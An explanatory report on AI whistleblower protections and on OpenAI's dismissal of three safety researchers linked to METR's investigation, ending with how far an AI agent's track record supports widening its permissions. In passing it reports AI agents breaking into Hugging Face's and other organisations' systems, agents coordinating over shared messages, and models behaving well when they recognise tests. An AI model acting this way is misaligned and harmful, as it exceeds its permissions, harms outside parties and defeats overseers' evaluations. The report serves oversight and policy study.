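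A court can award lawyers' fees to an employee who sues and wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends, after considering whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. Lawyers disagree about whether employees can also claim damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that they can. The statutory section doesn't mention damages, though it preserves remedies under other state laws. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts further litigation over the question. State officials can also fine an employer for retaliation, but only up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum fine for breaking a safety framework.

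Earlier versions of the bill protected more people, including contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Their removal matters because AI developers often hire contractors to attack models and look for flaws. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would have to speak up before knowing whether the court would agree.

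Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for covered employees but may protect more disclosures. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against someone who in good faith discloses a violation of the Act. The amendment doesn't specify whom the person must tell, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the press. By the same reasoning, it might protect an employee who speaks to one of the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

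### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of many EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a whistleblower's report. METR notes that employees can enforce these protections if EU law governs their contracts, so a researcher in San Francisco generally can't.

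The Directive also protects only reports about breaches of law, or about conduct that defeats the law's purpose. But the gap in protection is smaller than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the Act, and an employee with reasonable grounds to believe her information is true can report it even if nobody has been hurt. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so an employee worried about a model that only her colleagues use may have a weaker case.

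An employee in the EU can report to her company or directly to a public authority, such as the European AI Office, which has an online reporting tool. Before going to the press, she normally has to report to an authority and wait for it to act, usually for up to three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go directly to the press in the exceptional cases that OpenAI's policy for European staff reflects, such as an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the authority is colluding with the company.

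In three months, a company could finish training a model, give it to staff and release it while an authority was still considering the first report. The exception for imminent danger would then be very important, but an employee who relied on it would have to defend her judgement later in court.

### Securities rules and secret agreements

American securities law strongly protects people against contracts that silence them, but only on certain subjects. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million to settle charges that its agreements with clients had discouraged them from contacting the SEC.

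The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any reward for reporting to the SEC. OpenAI can't use a contract to stop an engineer from telling the SEC that the company misled investors about safety testing. But if the company told investors the truth about a dangerous model, the engineer may have no securities violation to report.

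Protection against dismissal depends on where the employee reports and who the employer is. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who complain inside the company, but it mainly covers publicly traded companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act may protect AI staff at these companies if they report fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. If Anthropic goes public as planned, its employees will gain this protection.

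### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI. It would also protect them if they report that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to national security or to people's health and safety. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature, because the danger need not involve a broken law. The danger also does not have to threaten 50 people. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

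The bill would protect people who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem, but not people who go to the press. Someone punished for reporting would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the company in federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first, which would make it harder for a company to keep the dispute private.

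*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research organisation, argues that the bill's phrase about a failure to respond may create two tests for protection. An engineer who found a danger on Monday and told a regulator on Tuesday might have to show both that the danger was real and that her company had already responded badly. AIWI and CARMA would remove the phrase, so that reporting the danger would be enough for protection.

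Employees could also lose their claims by missing a deadline. The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case in some circumstances, but complaints to the Department of Labor would follow the procedure in an aviation safety law, which gives employees 90 days to file. Unless Congress changes this, a researcher who spent four months looking for a lawyer might lose her claim before she could get to court.

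The bill had not passed by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill in some form, but the Senate failed to open debate on it in July, by a vote of 50 to 46. Debate had not begun by the start of November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

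In a letter, 22 outside groups urged the Senate committee in charge of the bill to back it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. A separate House package, the American Leadership in AI Act, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, Broadband Breakfast reports. All these bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

### Four people with the same information

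Suppose four people learn that a developer plans to release a model that could help an amateur spread a deadly virus. They have good evidence that its release could lead to thousands of deaths. Three of them tell a public authority, and the fourth tells a journalist. For the European column, assume that they work in the EU and that the release would breach the AI Act.

| | California | EU | US securities rules | Federal bill, if passed |
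|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected only if she reports a possible securities violation | Protected |
| Contractor who tests models | Probably not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | Protected | A contract can't stop him from contacting the SEC | Protected |
| Former employee | Unclear if she reports after leaving | Protected | An exit agreement can't stop her from contacting the SEC | Protected, including against blacklisting |
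| Researcher who tells a journalist | Not clearly protected | Protected if she meets the conditions for going public | Not protected | Not protected |

Contractors have little protection in California, even though they may have tested a model more thoroughly than anyone else. Former employees can't be fired, but the company could threaten to sue them or discourage other developers from hiring them. California's SB 53 bans agreements that stop covered employees from reporting, but its text doesn't mention people who have left.

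The researcher who told the journalist might have had better protection if the release had also broken the law and she had reported it to an official. Legislators have reason to favor reports to officials, who can keep a secret and order an investigation. But LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal. The researcher could therefore follow the rules and keep her job, and the company could still release the model.

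### What whistleblowers achieve

The best evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing comes from cases of financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), traces who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. The media and industry regulators also exposed more of the frauds than the SEC.

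These figures are shares of the frauds that were caught, so they don't give the chance of catching one and can't fill in the numbers missing from the first section's calculation. They do suggest that an audit is a poor substitute for employees who are willing to talk. An AI company may depend on such employees even more than a bank does, because few outsiders know enough to notice a skipped test.

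In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name, the person alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties as a result of speaking up. The researchers were surprised that anyone came forward.

Financial rewards seem to encourage people to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This reward is available more often in health care because the American government buys so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of those in other industries. Health care may differ from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large.

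Later research also suggests that employees report more when losing their job would do them less financial harm. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), found that employees in American states that raised unemployment benefits made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, by Jaron Wilde (2017), found that companies accused of punishing financial whistleblowers had fewer accounting irregularities afterwards than similar companies did, and that the improvement lasted at least two years. Some of these companies may have improved because regulators were watching them more closely, but the threat of exposure appears to change behaviour.

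None of these studies isolates the effect of a law against retaliation, but their results are a reason to doubt that such a law would be enough for AI employees, who often hold equity worth more than several years' pay. The federal bill offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but copying that programme would help only when a company had broken the law, because there is no fine to share for a danger that breaks no law. Congress could instead pay a fixed award for information that led a developer to correct a serious danger.

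### Secrets, leaks and false accusations

AI companies object that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. This objection is strongest for documents that describe how to train a model. But an employee can usually report that a company skipped a test without revealing how the model works. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people from trade secret claims if they give information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

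SB 53 and the federal bill limit who can receive reports, which answers much of this objection. California also exempts employees' reports from its public records law. Before passing a report on to other officials, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but it can contain only anonymised totals and nothing that would compromise those interests.

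A government leak that showed criminals how to steal a model or make a weapon would be more serious than a leak to a competitor. A state office with ordinary email may be a bad place to keep such details. It would be safer for officials to take a short description first and then inspect sensitive evidence at the company or in a secure government facility. Whistleblowers also wouldn't have to copy files and risk being fired for mishandling them. LawAI complains that SB 53 doesn't require officials to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, a gap the state could easily fill.

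Some employees will make false accusations out of spite or to protect themselves from a dismissal they expect. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, so it doesn't protect someone who invents a danger, and the EU Directive requires governments to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Both laws still protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, if she had reasonable grounds for her belief. That seems right, since people who had to be certain would wait too long. Rewards could attract weak claims, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the stronger incentives in health care had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

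### When the employer gives another reason

A company that wants to punish a critic will rarely admit it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a planned product and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't show which account is true.

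When an employee claims she was punished for speaking up, the company holds most of the evidence. It has the managers' messages and performance reviews, and it knows how it treated others who broke the same rules. Safety researchers are especially exposed to this kind of retaliation because they handle secrets every day and talk to outsiders as part of their work. If many of them break a rule about sharing documents but the company dismisses only the one who complained, the dismissal may be retaliation even though she did break the rule. She would need records about her colleagues to show this.

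Legislators have tried to help by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. Under SB 53, a dismissed employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts don't put numbers on these standards, but suppose a judge thinks her report contributed and sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her regardless. The company would win on that question under an ordinary more-likely-than-not test, but would probably lose under SB 53.

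California's general whistleblower law has the same test. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman at PPG, said the company dismissed him after he reported his supervisor for ordering staff to mix paint in the wrong colours, so that a shop would have to get rid of slow-selling stock. PPG blamed his poor sales. A federal judge rejected his claim because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. In 2022 California's highest court ruled that he didn't have to, because an employer can have a genuine complaint about someone's work and still act partly in retaliation.

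The EU Directive is even more generous to employees. An employee only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good grounds for its action.

A favourable burden of proof hasn't guaranteed that whistleblowers win. Sarbanes-Oxley has much the same test as SB 53 and the proposed federal AI bill. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the Act's first three years and found that the Department of Labor decided for the employee in only 3.6% of its initial investigations. Many people lost for technical reasons, such as missing a deadline or working for a company the Act didn't cover. These figures are old and leave out settlements, and some of the claims were surely weak. Still, they suggest that AI employees could struggle under the federal bill, which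 would send them to the same department, and under SB 53, because it is unclear exactly who that law covers.

Even a strong case can take years. Trevor Murray, an analyst at UBS, said the bank fired him in 2012 for refusing to slant his research, while UBS blamed cost-cutting. A jury sided with Murray, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that he didn't need to prove UBS had meant to retaliate. But in 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury's instructions. For an AI researcher, the temporary orders available under SB 53 may help more than eventual damages, because a judge could put her back at work within weeks, while the model she warned about was still in development.

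## What does OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers show?

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers say the reason was their safety advocacy or their work with outside researchers. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. But Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for an outside investigation, so the case is a good test of whether the safeguards for internal critics cover the people auditors rely on.

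### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

The fullest public account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders at OpenAI and its main rivals. In the summer of 2026, Wang also signed a letter from staff at AI companies calling for slower development.

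That summer, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

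Meanwhile METR was investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with Korbak as its technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Greenblatt was therefore an approved investigator of the attack while also campaigning from outside the company on model design, which OpenAI guarded closely. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

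On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

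### The letter and what followed

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and three advisory and oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and others. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes a further request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

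OpenAI had already told its staff that it "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations. On 9 October its research leaders published a note saying that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (The Indian Express, 2026). They denied that the researchers were dismissed for raising safety concerns, and said they generally kept employment matters private. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

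Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to respond. By the start of December, neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public.

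The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI kept METR, which was one of the four assessors that signed agreements with the company on 16 November. That is to OpenAI's credit, but it is weak evidence about the dismissals, because a company can want an evaluator's report and still want to get rid of an employee who pressed for the evaluator to see more.

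### What the two sides dispute

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The mishandling went beyond work with an evaluator | Which messages broke which rule |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use wasn't the only reason | What the deleted messages contained |
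| An executive's email | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem | What the problem was |
| The leak about Astra | None of the three was the source; Greenblatt also denies it | The public statements don't identify a source | Who the source was |
| Reasons | Nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled | The company doesn't discuss individual cases | What the investigators concluded |

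Neither side disputes the dismissals, the leak inquiry or Korbak's role in METR's work. Most of the other claims come from parties with a stake in the dispute. Korbak and Balesni describe conversations with managers that OpenAI hasn't confirmed, and OpenAI cites findings it hasn't published.

OpenAI's position is hardest to understand in Wang's case. She says managers told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the company didn't object to the access. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they are "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, opening one email and reporting it immediately was such a mistake. So either she did something else that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, or the company was much less forgiving than it claims.

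The researchers' account also has gaps. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as writing that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". This is a weaker claim than saying they followed the written policy, because staff may routinely ignore a rule. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution in case a phone is stolen, but they also destroy a record that could have cleared the researchers or supported the case against them. An employer has good reason to want a lasting record of what its staff tell an outside investigator about a serious incident.

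OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. In October prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nothing links the three researchers to him. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff had long complained about lax controls, and that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. This makes it more plausible that the crackdown on leaks was sincere, and more likely that OpenAI had started to enforce rules it previously applied loosely, which would fit the researchers' complaint that the norms had shifted.

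### Was contact with METR a protected disclosure?

OpenAI's reporting policy and California's SB 53 almost certainly would not protect Korbak, because neither covers reports to a private evaluator. Both deal with employees who report a problem to an authority, whereas Korbak's employer had assigned him to answer METR's questions. If he told METR something useful but unwelcome, he may have been doing his job, breaking a confidentiality rule, or both.

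The researchers might have a stronger legal claim based on what they said inside the company. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who warn a superior about a catastrophic danger. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they could reasonably argue that dealing with critical safety incidents was part of their job. Wang, a program manager, might find that harder to argue. All three would have to show that they had described a specific and substantial danger. A court might find a warning about future models that nobody can monitor too general, unless the researchers had tied it to a particular model or to a broken commitment in OpenAI's published framework.

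### Who could review the decision?

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the most obvious internal reviewer. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) point out that, under OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The committee could argue that dismissing an auditor's main contact is such a decision, though OpenAI could answer that it is an ordinary personnel matter.

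But the committee isn't fully independent, because it is part of the organisation whose decision it would judge. The researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members, so some directors might also be witnesses. Outsiders know little about how active the committee is. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had to ask OpenAI what part the committee had played in overseeing the company's work with independent auditors.

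A court would be more independent, and could order OpenAI to hand over managers' messages. If California law covers their jobs, the researchers could also ask the state's Labor Commissioner to investigate retaliation, provided they file a complaint within a year of the dismissals. Either route could be slow, and a settlement might keep the evidence private.

Casar and his colleagues can ask questions but can't compel OpenAI to answer. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) had already called the company's answers about its security incidents "insufficient". House committees will have Democratic chairs from January 2027 and could issue subpoenas. Still, politicians are poorly suited to deciding an individual employment dispute, and a public hearing could expose the confidential information that OpenAI says it was protecting.

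### What evidence would distinguish retaliation from discipline?

OpenAI dismissed the researchers about five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack and a month after a damaging leak, so the timing fits both retaliation for the report and discipline for the leak. It would be more revealing to know whether any manager had discussed removing them before the leak. Investigators should also find out who chose the people to question, and whether the managers who decided on the dismissals had clashed with the three over METR's access or the design of new models.

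The explanation for the dismissals also depends on what the messages contained. If one of the researchers sent Greenblatt details of Astra's design, discipline would be a convincing explanation even though Greenblatt was working for METR, because METR had hired him to study an attack. If the messages contained only logs that OpenAI had agreed to share, the company would have a much weaker case. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the researchers' claim that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". A reviewer could check this by comparing what Balesni sent with the original and reading OpenAI's authorisation for him to talk to Greenblatt.

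The best evidence may be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees had used disappearing messages for work with outsiders, and four of the ten were outspoken critics. If the company picked three of the ten to dismiss without regard to their views, the chance that all three would be critics is

(4/10) × (3/9) × (2/8) = 1/30, or about 3%.

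That would be good reason to suspect that their views had counted against them, but not proof. The critics might have had more contact with outsiders or shared more sensitive material, so a reviewer would need to compare what each person did. OpenAI questioned other people in its leak inquiry and presumably knows which of them had used Signal. The public doesn't know who these people were or what happened to them.

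### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI has had disputes like this before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its superalignment team, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believed the company was using the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had also refused to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign after it removed Altman in 2023. OpenAI later said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

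OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 over alleged discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode that would allow sexual content.

| Dismissal | Concern the person had raised | OpenAI's stated reason | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Weak security | Leaking information | The document was harmless and the reason a pretext |
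| Safety executive, January 2026 | A sexual-content feature and children's safety | Sex discrimination | The accusation is false |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Hard-to-monitor models, outside access and the pace of development | Mishandling sensitive information | They leaked nothing and the reasons were pretexts |

In all three cases, OpenAI gave a reason that would justify a dismissal if it were true, but the public couldn't check it. Three such cases in two and a half years make it reasonable to ask for more evidence next time, but they don't establish a pattern of retaliation. Newspapers report the firing of a well-known critic but rarely that of someone dismissed for leaking who had never criticised the company. Critics would therefore be overrepresented in news reports of dismissals even if OpenAI treated everyone alike.

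Aschenbrenner at least knew which document OpenAI objected to, so he could describe it and let others judge. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they can't answer the accusation properly because they don't know what it is. Mowshowitz thinks the explanation Aschenbrenner received made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company may have decided to explain less. That would be understandable, but it would leave remaining staff with little idea what they must avoid.

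### Why audits depend on staff who can speak

Auditors can ask only for records they know about, so they need someone inside the company to tell them which systems keep logs, what the labels mean and what is missing. METR and Redwood Research received a fuller set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only after they noticed gaps. An employee who knows the systems can point out such gaps at the start of an audit, if he isn't afraid his managers will call it disloyal.

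Employees also know which warnings management heard and ignored. Constantin reports that the House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, claims two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI didn't mention these warnings in a written reply to Casar on 31 August. An auditor who relied on the company's written answers could have concluded that nobody had foreseen the problem.

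An earlier inquiry at OpenAI shows how hard it is to interpret employees' silence. After the board removed Altman in 2023 and he returned, an outside investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators. The conclusion may still have been right, but the investigators could not have told whether any employees who stayed silent were afraid or had nothing to report.

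Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that insiders will talk about problems only if it is "safe and easy", with a clear contact point and legal protection. After the October dismissals, Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Korbak is an interested party, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. Both accounts could be true, because the researchers who still work with those groups may be the ones whose work seldom produces bad news.

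Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if the company doesn't explain it. If OpenAI had told its staff that someone had sent Astra's design to an outsider, they would know not to do the same. Without that explanation, a careful employee may decide it is safest to avoid evaluators altogether, which would damage the audit as much as deliberate retaliation would.

### What would reduce the conflict

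OpenAI could start with the written rules the researchers asked for. These rules should name the evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss with them, the approved channels and a person who can quickly approve anything else. Anthropic's guidance to its staff on talking to METR partly does this. Clear rules would also help a company act against real leakers, who could no longer claim to have misunderstood them. OpenAI agreed with the researchers' main recommendations on 9 October, but its public note contained no such rules.

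If rules confined every conversation to company channels, managers could read what employees tell the evaluator. METR has therefore asked for private interviews. OpenAI may object that it couldn't trace a leak without knowing who had spoken to whom. The evaluator could keep a confidential record of interviews and let an independent investigator inspect it if there were good evidence of a leak. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers employees much less protection, because Apollo may need the company to attest to what an employee said.

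A dismissed employee should also get the reasons in writing, including the rule broken, the date and a description of the information involved. The letter could leave out the secret itself and still give the employee specific claims to contest. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private explains why it wouldn't publish such a letter, but it could still send one to the employee. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns.

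An outside reviewer could examine a proposed dismissal before it became final if the employee had recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator. The reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with technical advisers, would see the messages, compare the case with others and publish only a conclusion. Companies would reasonably worry that this might leave a leaker at work for weeks, but they could suspend the person on full pay and cut off access at once, with 14 days for the review. They would also reasonably worry that safety staff might become almost impossible to dismiss. This is less serious than it sounds, because the reviewer would decide only whether the company had a genuine reason for the dismissal and applied the same standard to everyone. If OpenAI's findings are as strong as it claims, it could still ask for such a review of the October dismissals, provided the three researchers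 agreed.

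## Must a developer reveal an AI's record before letting it do more?

METR needed Korbak's help because it was trying to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Outsiders also need records of how an AI system has used its existing freedom before they can judge whether it should have more. Developers decide a system's permissions, meaning what it may do without human approval: the tools, data and networks it can use and how long it can work alone. Its track record is the documented history of what it has done under those permissions, including incidents and near misses. California's SB 53 makes developers report some serious incidents, but it doesn't make them publish a system's track record before they widen its permissions.

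### Why a developer might widen permissions and keep quiet

An AI agent is much more useful if it can work for days, browse the web and change code without asking before every step, but each of these permissions also gives it new ways to cause trouble. Developers give their own systems a lot of freedom. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about METR's Frontier Risk Report, describes agents working with broad permissions on the research that will produce their successors.

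If a developer publishes an AI's track record, customers and regulators can judge whether the developer should let the AI do more. But publication also exposes the company to blame and lawsuits, and it may help rivals copy a training method or criminals copy a break-in. After OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent the company 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

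Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving an AI wider permissions would earn its developer 100 units and cause three incidents each month. Publishing an incident costs the developer 40 units, so publishing all three would cost 120, more than the permissions earn. A hidden incident has a 0.1 chance of coming out anyway, at a cost of 100, so hiding all three has an expected cost of only 30. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore widen the permissions and hide the incidents. A developer that has promised full disclosure will leave the permissions as they are and fall behind this rival.

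Holding an AI back may be the right decision if the incidents would do more harm than the extra work is worth. But the public can't judge that if the developer hides the incidents.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. Assume that every task had the same chance q of failing and that no task affected another. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

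(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, 30,000 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could have 100 failures a day and still stay within the bound of 1 in 10,000. Leaving one incident out of the record can also make a false claim look well supported. One failure in 30,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, or 1 in 6,300. The developer would then need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 10,000.

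Rare failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six.

The 3/n formula also relies on assumptions that AI agents can easily violate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in July, but about 1,200 of them shared messages and about 700 joined the attack. A thousand runs in which agents copy one another provide much less evidence than a thousand separate ones. The mix of tasks matters too, because a record built on easier tasks might have looked perfect.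 OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

The bound doesn't apply to new permissions. An agent that can only read files can't delete the wrong ones, so its 30,000 clean runs provide no evidence of how often it would if it could, and n for that kind of failure is zero. Evidence also builds up slowly after the agent gets the new permission. If it uses that permission in 1% of tasks, only 300 of the next 30,000 clean runs are relevant, and the bound for those is 3/300, or 1%.

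Longer tasks cause a similar problem. If an agent's chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 for each hour it works, it will fail in about 1% of 100-hour tasks. That chance may also rise during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

A model's test record can be almost worthless if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real work is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the developer may not know which 3,000 runs to count. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. When OpenAI reran the July test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency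 to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

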